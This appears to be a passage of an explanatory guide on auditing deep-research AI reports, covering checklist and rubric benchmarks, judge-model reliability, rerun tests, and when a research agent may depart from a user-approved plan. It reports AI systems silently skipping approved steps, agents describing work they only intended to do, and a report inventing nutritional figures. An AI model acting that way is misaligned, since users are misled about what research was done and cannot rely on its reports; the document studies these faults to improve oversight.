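The report does not show that either scheme meets all four conditions, so its last sentence is unsupported. The words "opened every year recently" would fit an answer about 2026 or 2028 equally well, so the system probably did not address the date.

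The audit needs a row for each scheme because the bakery needs a single scheme that meets all four conditions. On a checklist with one line per condition, this report would score three out of four, since it settles the place, the staff limit and the ovens for at least one scheme. A report could even score four out of four if one scheme was open in 2027 and a different one paid for ovens.

The middle columns help locate the fault. The plan included step E, but the log has no search for deadlines, so the system skipped the step and the baker can ask for that search. The fault would be in the planning if the plan had no such step, or in the writing if the system had found the dates but left them out of the report.

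Sometimes the information needed to settle a condition isn't available yet. If the report stated that neither funder had published its 2027 dates, the right verdict would be "reported as unknown". That answer addresses the year the bakery asked about, and the baker would know to contact the funders.

An audit this short takes perhaps ten minutes by hand. Its main weakness is that it doesn't check whether each sentence is true, so the baker should also open the sources behind the sentences that decide the answer. It also can't find requirements the question never stated, such as a rule against firms that rent their premises.

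### What the published checklists measure

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of check on 17 systems. The benchmark has 100 tasks and took more than 1,500 hours of human work. GPT-5 turned each question into a checklist, which experts reviewed. The checklist for a question about the US market for business AI services has nine items, including whether the report gives the market's size for 2024 and 2025 and whether it focuses on the US.

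The nine deep-research systems passed between 61.6% and 89.3% of the items. GPT-5 with ordinary web search passed 83.4%, but two open-source deep-research systems built on GPT-5 passed only 61.6% and 65.3%. Wang, Ming and colleagues suggest that these systems retrieve more than they can keep track of and lose material when they compress it. The comparison did not isolate that cause, but it shows that a capable model can cover less of the question when it runs inside more elaborate software.

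The judge model passes a checklist item only if the report delivers everything the item requires. A description of how one might find the answer scores 0, which is sensible. A statement such as "Data not found" also scores 0, which penalizes a report for honestly saying that the 2027 dates are not yet available. An invented date would probably pass, because the judge receives the question, the checklist and the report but not the sources. A separate test in the benchmark checks whether citations support their claims.

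*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, by a team at OPPO, presents FINDER, a benchmark that uses shorter checklists. Its 100 tasks have three to five checklist items each, 419 in total. Pass rates ranged from 44.9% for WebThinker to 72.2% for the open-source system MiroFlow working in English. Google's system had a pass rate of 63.0%, and the o3 version of OpenAI's system had 57.5%.

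Experts wrote the checklist items partly to organize what the question asked and partly to add requirements it did not mention, so these figures are not the share of the users' conditions that the reports met. In one task, the user asks how the need for closure, a dislike of uncertainty, affects whether people accept misinformation. The user wants at least 6,000 words, citations in APA style and at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. None of the five checklist items tests these three requirements, so a report could pass the whole checklist without meeting them. However, one item does test for practical interventions, which the user did not request.

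FINDER's checklist captures something that general quality scores miss. Tongyi-DeepResearch had the lowest RACE score but the second-highest checklist pass rate, 67.5%. The judge applies the checklist to the finished report, so the OPPO team goes too far in describing the checklist scores as a measure of how well a system follows the intended research workflow.

A closely related fault in the team's failure analysis, "failure to understand requirements", made up 10.6% of the recorded failures. It occurs when a system responds to keywords instead of the user's problem. In the team's example, the user asked for a ranked table of the ten leading research groups in quantum networks. The system AFM explained at length how to produce such a ranking but named no groups. Its explanation would apply to almost any field, and an audit would fail it on the first row.

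### Rubrics for a single task

A rubric can cover more than the stated conditions, including the quality of the reasoning and what an expert would expect. In *ResearchRubrics* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks, at a cost of more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per task. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, marks a mandatory criterion, and negative weights penalize faults such as irrelevant material. The score is

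$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it does not.

An average of this kind can be high even when a report omits something essential. Suppose a rubric for the bakery gives 5 points for each of the four conditions, 3 each for official sources and an explanation of how to apply, and 2 for the size of the grants. A report that does everything except check the date scores 23 out of 28, or 0.82. For comparison, Google's, OpenAI's and Perplexity's products averaged 0.68, 0.66 and 0.57 on the benchmark. The bakery would do better to treat the four conditions as a separate pass-or-fail test and use the score only to compare reports that pass.

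Requirements that the question left unstated accounted for nearly half of the failures in an average task that had any, and they get most of the attention in the results. But explicit requirements accounted for roughly a quarter, so these products also missed things users had plainly asked for.

DeepResearch Bench II uses far more criteria per task, about 71 on average (9,430 for 132 tasks), according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). Its developers extracted them automatically from investigative articles by experts, revised them by hand, and spent more than 400 hours on expert review. This takes much less human time per criterion. However, a criterion taken from an article may reflect what the writer chose to discuss as well as what the question requires, so a report could lose points for omitting something the user never wanted.

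*DEER* (2025) combines a general rubric of 101 items with expert guidance for judging each task. The guidance matters because it is hard to judge whether a report meets the user's request without knowing what the request demands. In tests with *DEER*, systems produced plausible reports with citations but had difficulty fully satisfying expert-level requests.

Other rubrics are a poor test of fit because they describe a subject or a type of report. *RubricAtlas* (2026) collects analyses that recur in expert reports of the same type. A rubric for reports on business grants might require amounts, eligibility and deadlines, but it would not contain this bakery's staff limit. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 44,102 criteria for 144 cases, built from networks of related facts on Wikipedia. The criteria measure how broadly and deeply a report covers those facts, and the best of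 16 agents reached 57.0%. This helps someone who wants to learn a subject, but a high score does not show that a report respects a user's limits, since a survey of French grants since 2010 might cover the topic well and still be useless to the bakery.

### MiroEval's scores for the finished report

*MiroEval*, the source of the traceability scores, also rates the reports themselves. These are the ranges for the 13 systems on its 70 text tasks, out of 100:

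| Score | Lowest | Highest | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 61.2 | 80.6 | 78.2 |
| Instruction-following | 67.9 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Specificity | 48.1 | 71.7 | 69.1 |

The instruction-following score comes closest to measuring whether a report answers the question asked. Ye and colleagues say that the top systems all score high on it and that it no longer helps tell them apart. But these scores are averages of a judge's ratings, so a score of 82 could come from reports that all follow most instructions or from a mix of perfect reports and reports that miss something essential. Absolute scores also depend on the judge, and the combined scores for report quality were 15 to 19 points higher with the Gemini judge.

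The low specificity scores may not be evidence that reports are too general, because Ye and colleagues interpret specificity as detail backed by evidence. A report with exact amounts, rules and closing dates for five schemes would be highly specific even if all five excluded firms with fewer than ten staff. If no scheme meets all four conditions, a short statement to that effect might be exactly right despite having little detail. It is also unclear what the score measures, since the caption to the results calls it "Query Specification" and the method describes a group of criteria that a model generates for each task.

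Those generated criteria can show when a report goes outside the user's scope. In one task, reports had to analyse the top 20 companies in a ranking of software vendors. ChatGLM's report used ElevenLabs, which was not among the 20, as a main example, and scored 2.5 out of 10 for keeping to the list. MiroThinker-H1's report scored 9.8. But the group containing this criterion carried only 7% of the total weight, so a score of 0 for the whole group would have lowered the total by at most 0.7 points out of 10.

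In a second task, the user wanted feeding advice for a sick cat, based on photographs of tinned food, but most of the labels gave no nutritional values. One criterion in the rubric gave credit for acknowledging this gap. MiniMax's report instead gave precise fat percentages for several products and scored 0.8 out of 10. Inventing those figures might have been safer under LiveResearchBench's rule about missing data.

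### Changing one condition and running the system again

A more direct test is to change one condition in the question, run the system again and compare the conclusions. Nobody appears to have validated this test as a check on deep-research reports. The closest evidence comes from the earlier studies that changed one fact about the user or altered a detail to make a puzzle impossible. The test differs from experiments that edit the plan because it changes the question and lets the system write a new plan.

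The baker needs at least one fact that should make the two reports differ. Suppose the baker knows that one scheme closes for good in December 2026. A report about grants open in 2026 can recommend it, and a report about 2027 should not. The size of the grant and the rules on ovens should be the same in both reports. Writing down these predictions before the second run makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

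One rerun can show that the system ignored a condition, as when the baker changes Lyon to Lille and the report still recommends a Lyon grant. A difference between the two reports is much weaker evidence that the system applied the condition, because reports on the same question vary a great deal, as Pykälä and Kaski found.

Repeated runs solve part of this problem. Suppose four of five reports about 2026 recommend the expiring scheme and none of five reports about 2027 do. If the date had no effect, all four recommendations would fall in the 2026 group only about 2% of the time:

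$$\frac{\binom{5}{4}}{\binom{10}{4}} = \frac{5}{210} \approx 0.024.$$

If the scheme instead appears in four of five reports for each year, the system is probably ignoring the date. Doing ten 20-minute runs one after another takes more than three hours, which is reasonable for a company choosing a product but too long for a baker with one question about ovens.

A system can pass the test with superficial changes. It could replace "fewer than ten staff" with "sixty staff" throughout the report and leave the recommendations alone, so one has to compare the conclusions, not the wording. The test also evaluates the system more than the report in hand, since a system that usually handles dates well may still have missed the date this time.

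### Guessing the question from the report

If a report answers a specific question, a reader who has not seen the question should be able to work out roughly what it was. Es, James and colleagues used this idea for short answers in *RAGAS* (2023), a method for evaluating retrieval-augmented generation. A model reads the answer and writes $n$ questions that it could be answering. Software then compares each of these with the original question:

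$$AR = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sim}(q, q_i).$$

Here $AR$ is answer relevance, $q$ is the original question, $q_i$ is a generated question, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close $q$ and $q_i$ are in meaning, using numerical representations of the text.

This formula is poorly suited to the bakery's problem. A question about grants open in 2026 and one about grants open in 2027 have nearly the same wording and subject, so their similarity would probably be very high. A deep-research report may also repeat the question in its title and introduction, which would reveal the answer.

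A better version for long reports would remove the title, introduction and headings, have a model list the conditions that the user probably set, and compare that list with the real conditions. From the short report about the Clean Kitchens Fund, a model would probably infer that a bakery near Lyon wanted help to buy electric ovens. It would have no reason to guess 2027, so the comparison would correctly show that the date is missing from the report.

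The model would probably also miss the limit of ten staff, although the report settles that condition for the national fund by stating that the fund accepts any firm with fewer than 50 employees. That sentence doesn't indicate the bakery's size. So if the model fails to recover a condition, that is a reason to check the report more closely, not proof of a fault. The opposite error is also possible, because a sentence such as "this advice is for bakeries with fewer than ten staff" reveals a condition without showing that any scheme meets it.

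No published study appears to have tested this proposed adaptation on deep-research reports. The benchmarks now use checklists for much the same purpose, but they start with the question and check whether the report meets its requirements. That order is usually better when the question is available. Inferring the question from the report could still help an editor decide quickly which of a hundred reports to audit first.

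### Comparing with a report on the general question

The last check is to remove the conditions from the question, have the same system answer the more general question, and compare the two reports. For the bakery, the general question could be "Which grants help French businesses buy new equipment?" The baker would then cross out every conclusion in the original report that also appears in the general one. If only the word "bakery" and some advice about ovens remain, the original report probably made little use of the other conditions.

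This proposal also lacks published validation. It requires at least one more run, and ordinary variation between runs limits it just as it limits the test of changing a condition. Two very similar reports suggest that the conditions had little effect, but two reports may differ only because the system found different sources. A long general report might also contain the specific answer. If it included a full table of staff limits and 2027 deadlines, the bakery's report could match it and still be a good answer.

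A judge model could make the comparison less dependent on shared names. It would read both reports without their titles and choose the one that answers the bakery's question. A success rate near 50% over many such pairs would mean the judge could not tell the specific reports from the general ones. A high rate would be harder to interpret, since the judge might rely on a single mention of Lyon.

Ye and colleagues used a related comparison to select questions for *MiroEval*. A model answered each candidate question from memory, and a second model call judged whether the answer was good enough. Of 96 questions that had already passed a test of whether they needed research, 50 remained after this step. A system could have done well on some of the 46 dropped questions with general knowledge. For the same reason, a sensible, well-organized report is weak evidence of research into the bakery's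 case if a model could have written most of it without searching.

### How well judge models agree with people

Judge models make these checks practical on a large scale, but their reliability depends heavily on what they are asked to decide. In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Wang, Ming and colleagues reported that a judge scoring each report from 1 to 5 agreed with people less than 50% of the time. Their paper reports agreement under 60% for ratings from 0 to 10. The judges tended to rate reports favourably overall, give vague reasons and miss specific errors.

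| What the judge decides | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One rating from 1 to 5 (Wang, Ming and colleagues) | Below 50% |
| Whether a report contains a required finding (*DRBench*) | 91.3% |
| Whether a report passes a checklist item (OPPO team) | Alpha of 0.80 to 0.87 |
| Whether a report meets a criterion, yes or no (Sharma and colleagues) | F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Whether it meets a criterion fully, partly or not at all (Sharma and colleagues) | F1 of 0.53 to 0.57 |

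The rows use different measures, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Part of the advantage of narrow questions also comes from chance, because random answers match more often when there are fewer options. Two people who chose at random would agree half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only a fifth of the time on a scale from 1 to 5. In *DRBench*, agreement was 91.3% on 264 decisions, with a kappa of 0.68. If both figures describe the same pairs of verdicts, chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement.

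LiveResearchBench's 100% human agreement on checklist items is less impressive than it sounds. A person judged 72 items, then read the verdicts and reasons of three judge models and chose the one closest to their own view. The choice always included Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. But when those two models disagree on a yes-or-no item, one of them must match the person. They disagreed about 11% of the time across the benchmark. The result is therefore informative only where the two models gave the same verdict, which the person never rejected. Reading the models' reasons before choosing may also have influenced the person.

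Ratings of whole reports are less reliable. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu et al., 2025) compared a judge with three experts on 120 reports. On a scale from 0 to 4, the judge's quality scores differed from the experts' average by 0.72 points per report. The four products in the paper's main test had overall quality scores between 2.93 and 3.54, a range of 0.61. Averaging over 100 questions reduces random error, but the score for a single report could easily be off by more than the gap between the best and worst product. The error may also be larger on new reports, because the team had adjusted the judge's instructions to fit those 120.

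People disagree about overall quality too. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), experts agreed with one another on 68.4% of comparisons between two reports. A judge that matches one expert on 70% of such comparisons may therefore be doing about as well as another expert would. Checking whether a report gives a 2027 closing date is much easier than judging its overall quality.

The wording of a criterion also matters. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples improved agreement by 1 to 4 points, but having a model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points. They think the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis. For the bakery, "open for applications in 2027" is a safer criterion to give the judge than an elaborate paragraph about the timeliness of funding information. The "reported as unknown" verdict can be a second yes-or-no question, which avoids the difficulties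 of partial credit.

None of these studies tested conditions such as a date or a staff limit separately, so anyone who relies on a judge to check them should test it first. *RubricAtlas* used controlled deletions to test its scoring, and the same method works on a small scale. The baker could delete "Firms with fewer than 50 employees can apply" from the report and run the judge again. The verdict on staff for the national fund should change to "not settled", and the other seven should stay the same. The baker could also insert the phrase "for bakeries planning ahead to 2027" without adding any dates. If the judge now marks the date as settled, it is matching words rather than checking whether the report answers the question.

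## When should a system depart from its plan?

A system should change its plan when its research shows that the plan would answer the question badly or not at all, and it should tell the user what it changed. In the available experiments, systems that could revise their plans mostly gave better answers than systems that could not, but the experiments did not check whether users learned of the changes. Researchers in medicine and psychology have faced the same problem for longer, and their rules let them change a published plan as long as they declare and explain the changes in the final paper.

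### The case for keeping to the plan

The user approved the plan and relies on it. If the system drops step E, even for a good reason, the baker still counts on a check that never took place.

A fixed plan also makes the work easier to check, because almost any run can look complete if it is checked against the latest version of a plan that the system itself can revise.

Fixing the questions in advance also makes it harder to choose them to suit the answers. If a question was about grants for 2027 and the system found only grants for 2026, it could drop the year from the question without saying so, and a reader would need the original list to notice.

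Replanning has costs of its own. According to *Learning When to Plan* (2025), an agent should make a new plan only when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. In simplified notation, the condition is

$$V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{current}} > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}},$$

where each $V$ is the result the agent can expect under that plan. The costs are the extra text the model has to process, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing course too often, such as switching back and forth between two subgoals. When a user has approved the plan, there is a further cost that the formula leaves out: the user no longer knows what the system is doing. A new plan can also rest on a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that replanning can follow faulty observations, as when a system reads an outdated page, concludes that a grant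 has closed, and stops investigating it.

On some tasks, frequent replanning brings no measurable benefit. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that chose each action after seeing the last result with agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when a step failed. Across about 3,000 questions and four models, the step-by-step agents used two to three times as many tokens, and there was no statistical evidence that they were more accurate.

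The researchers used questions whose steps a planner could work out in advance, such as whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company. They say that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory work. Their trigger for replanning would also miss many problems in web research. A step usually counted as failed when it returned no valid result, so if a search for a 2027 deadline found a 2026 date, the plan would continue unchanged.

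Revision can also move a plan away from what people wanted. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites and compared their plans with plans based on experts' annotations. After one round of replanning, the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks. But the share of expert steps that the plans matched exactly fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal planning language. In the formal plans, the share of expert steps missing altogether rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. The agents may have already finished some of those steps, since they could keep completed work and plan only the rest. Even so, the result suggests that a revised plan can be easier to carry out partly because it requires less work.

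### The case for changing it

A plan written before the first search may include a step that no source can satisfy. If the system follows that step anyway, it will leave the section empty or invent its contents, as in the corrosion report whose databases the system could not reach.

Two studies from 2026 compared fixed and revised plans within a single deep-research system. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) tested three versions of its system. One wrote a complete plan and never changed it, and another wrote a complete plan and edited it as results came in. The full system started with no plan and added a few sub-tasks at a time. After each sub-task, an agent reported its answer, its confidence and any remaining doubts. A coordinating agent then marked the sub-task as successful, uncertain or not found, and decided what to add. In the bakery example, such a system would add a step about a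 grant's deadline only after it had found the grant.

The second study, *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026), presents DecomposeR, a system that writes long reports. Its planner drafts a plan, sees the first search results, revises the plan once and then has to keep to it. The comparison version had to keep its first draft. Higher scores are better in every row:

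| System and benchmark | Fixed from the start | Revised | Grown as results came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGent, BrowseComp-Plus | 33.3 | 42.0 | 47.3 |
| DAGent, GAIA | 42.7 | 50.5 | 55.3 |
| DAGent, xbench-DeepSearch | 55.0 | 61.0 | 65.0 |
| DecomposeR, DeepResearch Bench | 35.1 | 41.8 | – |
| DecomposeR, HealthBench | 36.7 | 42.0 | – |
| DecomposeR, ResearchQA-Mini | 67.5 | 71.4 | – |

The fixed plan did worst every time. Across DAGent's 353 questions, the scores correspond to about 149 correct answers with the fixed plan, 176 with the edited plan and 193 with the plan that grew. The 17-question gap between the last two comes from a single run of each version, so some of it may be luck. The version that edited a complete plan also used 18% to 40% more tokens than the growing plan, depending on the benchmark, largely because its plan included sub-tasks that turned out not to matter.

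DAGent's questions have short answers, so the DecomposeR results are closer to ordinary use. But those results may overstate the value of revision, because the planner also uses its second turn to choose which pages to open. Both systems ran on fairly small models, and a stronger planner might write a better first draft. Still, the results agree with *DRBench*, where an agent that added steps after each round of research found the most facts.

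These findings are compatible with those of Otani and colleagues. Finding the grants is exploratory, so the plan for it should change with the results. Once the system has a list of grants, it can follow a fixed plan to check each one's staff limit, eligible equipment and deadline, because that task is well defined. The system should therefore be free to change where it searches and what it looks at next, but not which of the user's conditions it checks.

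### Branching and backtracking

*Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) examines how often commercial products change direction. It counts branches, which are the distinct research directions, hypotheses or subgoals a system pursues, and instances of backtracking, where the system revisits, revises or changes its line of reasoning. If the bakery's system looks into national grants, regional grants and tax credits, it has three branches. If it accepts a grant, later notices that the grant excludes small firms and goes back to its list, it has backtracked once.

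One study used 19 questions, most of which asked a system to identify a research dataset from a description. OpenAI's product branched and backtracked the most and had the highest average F1 score, 0.55, compared with 0.41 for Perplexity and 0.35 for Gemini. Reading more sources did not explain OpenAI's lead, since Perplexity used more than 40 per question on average, about twice as many as OpenAI. Perplexity backtracked relatively little, and Gemini tended to stop early.

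Java and colleagues think that OpenAI's changes of direction probably contributed to its score. That is plausible, but a comparison of three products cannot establish it, since a better model might both explore more and answer better. GPT-4o also counted the changes using the reasoning summaries that each product displayed, so a product that displayed more of its reasoning could appear to change direction more often. Neither measure records departures from a plan. Steps A and B are two branches that the baker approved, and a system can backtrack several times within step C without leaving the plan.

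### What human researchers do

Scientists have a strong reason to fix some of their plans in advance. In preregistration, researchers put their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a public, time-stamped record before they see the data. Researchers running clinical trials register their outcomes, the measurements they will use to judge whether a treatment works. A systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, often has a protocol that states the question, the databases to search and the rules for including a study.

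The danger is that researchers who can choose among many results will report the ones that look good. If a useless treatment has 14 independent outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to show a benefit, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51.$$

Real outcomes tend to be related, so the true chance is usually lower. But researchers who could pick a trial's main outcome afterwards would often find a favourable result.

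Scientists call such a change outcome switching. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, or 5.4 per trial. Authors declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they added. Discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials called for a correction.

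All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. It asks authors to report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons", rather than forbidding them. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, without judging the reasons. They followed the same rule in their own study by disclosing two outcomes they had added.

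Psychologists also often depart from their research plans without fully disclosing it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined the articles that earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because they could not clearly identify the final version or it lacked basic details. Two of the researchers compared the other 27 studies with their plans on six points, including sample size, the rules for excluding data, and the analysis. Two studies had no deviations, and one disclosed all of them. The other 24 had at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose.

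The team gave authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, so the true number of deviations may be higher. Many were minor. One study recruited 81 children instead of 80 and reported the mistake. The studies were also some of the first preregistered ones in the journal, but The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a newer analysis in which only 15 of 92 published studies had fully kept to their plans.

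Part of the explanation may be that disclosing a deviation seems risky. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of the researchers who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from the plan would make the study less credible, and 17% of those who had preregistered said this had happened to them. Journal editors seem less concerned about deviations that are disclosed. Willroth and Atherton (2024) asked 34 editors how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average was 3.3 if the authors had disclosed it and 1.3 if a reviewer had discovered it. Only a fifth of the editors they contacted were in the final sample, and those who replied may care more about openness than most editors do.

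### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a registered plan, which takes work to write and publicly commits named people, a deep-research plan takes a model seconds to write and may commit no one to anything. If the user never reads the plan and the software does not return it to the model, it is closer to a description of what such research usually involves, and a departure from it would be poor evidence of a fault.

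In a trial, changes made after researchers have seen the results are the most suspicious kind, but nearly every useful change in web research comes after the system has seen some results, because they provide information the planner lacked. The calculation about 14 outcomes also does not carry over directly, because most deep-research reports collect facts rather than test a hypothesis. It becomes more relevant when the user asks for a judgement, such as whether a supplement works, and the system can choose which studies to report.

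A program can save the approved plan and compare it with the search log with little effort, whereas Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial. A deep-research system could also carry out both the original step and its replacement, which is seldom possible in a trial. So although an AI's plan deserves less respect than a registered one, hiding changes to it is harder to excuse.

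### Sorting departures by reason and disclosure

The CONSORT rule separately tests whether a change had a good reason and whether the report declared it. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found switched primary outcomes in 104 of 212 trials, and only 16 of the 104 gave a justification in the report. Some of the other 88 may also have had good reasons, but readers could not tell from the reports.

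Willroth and Atherton suggest that a deviation is probably justified if it was strictly necessary or if it clearly improved the research. For a deep-research system, "improved" has to mean that the change served the user's question better, given what the system knew at the time. Disclosure should mean that the report itself mentions the change, since few users will compare a plan with a log of 80 searches. This gives four kinds of departure:

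| | Disclosed in the report | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | The user gets a better answer and knows how the system reached it | The answer may be right, but the user believes something false about the research |
| **Not justified** | The user can ask for the missing work | The user relies on work that the system had no good reason to skip |

Suppose the regional grants page is offline and the system uses the region's official bulletin instead. The change is necessary, and it does no harm if both sources carry the same rules. Citing the bulletin is probably enough disclosure. But the replacement has to be equivalent for its purpose. A copy of the grants page saved in 2025 might be fine for checking the staff limit but useless for the 2027 deadline. A report that relies on such a copy should give its date.

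Dropping a sub-question without telling the user is more serious, even if there was a good reason to drop it. If step C shows that every grant excludes firms with fewer than ten staff, the system doesn't need to check the deadlines in step E. But skipping step E because time ran out is not justified, since the bakery asked about 2027. The baker can't tell which of these happened unless the report includes a sentence explaining the omission. The system could also stop and ask the user before making a change that would remove one of their own conditions.

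A surprising find that raises a new question is often the best reason to depart from a plan. Suppose the system learns that the national fund rejects any firm that has already ordered its equipment. It should then find out when the bakery has to apply, although no step mentions this, and label the question as an addition. A useful test is whether the user would have wanted the question answered, whatever the answer. The question of whether to apply before buying passes this test, but a question about grants for gas boilers, added because the system happened to find several, does not. An addition also uses searches, so it can push out an approved step, in which case the report has to disclose both changes.

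### A short record of changes

Willroth and Atherton offer psychologists a table for reporting deviations. Each row has the type of change, the reason, when it happened, the original wording, a description, and the likely effect on how readers interpret the findings. A shorter version would suit a deep-research report. For the bakery, it might look like this:

| Approved step | What changed | Reason and time | Effect on the report |
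|---|---|---|---|
| B. Find regional grant schemes | Used the official bulletin, not the grants page | Page offline at search 14 | None expected |
| E. Check the deadlines for 2027 | Unfinished for the regional grant | No 2027 dates published as of search 61 | Cannot confirm that the grant will be open |
| None | Added: must the bakery apply before ordering? | Rule found at search 33 | New warning about when to buy |

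The psychologists' table also has a section for decisions that the plan left open. The bakery's system might have had to decide whether apprentices count towards the limit of ten staff. That decision could change which grants qualify, even though it doesn't depart from step C. Routine choices, such as the wording of each search, should stay out of the record so that it is short enough to read.

The model should not write the whole record from memory, because Fei and colleagues found that agents tend to describe the work they intended to do. Software could save a read-only, time-stamped copy of the approved plan before the first search, list the steps with no matching search, and require the model to account for each one. Matching searches to steps is difficult, so the software would make mistakes, but a user could correct a wrong entry more easily than notice a missing one.

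No deep-research product seems to issue its reports with a list of changes to the approved plan. OpenAI's activity history lists what the system did, but users have to compare it with the plan themselves. Munin can report unresolved sub-questions, and Baidu's system logs its planner's decisions, but neither lists the changes for the reader.

DAGent comes closest in its internal records. It never deletes a sub-task or changes its links to other sub-tasks, so a failed search stays in the record and the second attempt appears as a new entry. Each entry includes the agent's explanation and its doubts. The record also shows which sub-tasks contributed nothing to the answer, and these averaged 18% to 25% of the total, depending on the benchmark. But DAGent starts without a full plan, so users have nothing to approve or to compare with the result. A product could address this by saving the approved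 steps as the first entries and adding every later change below them.
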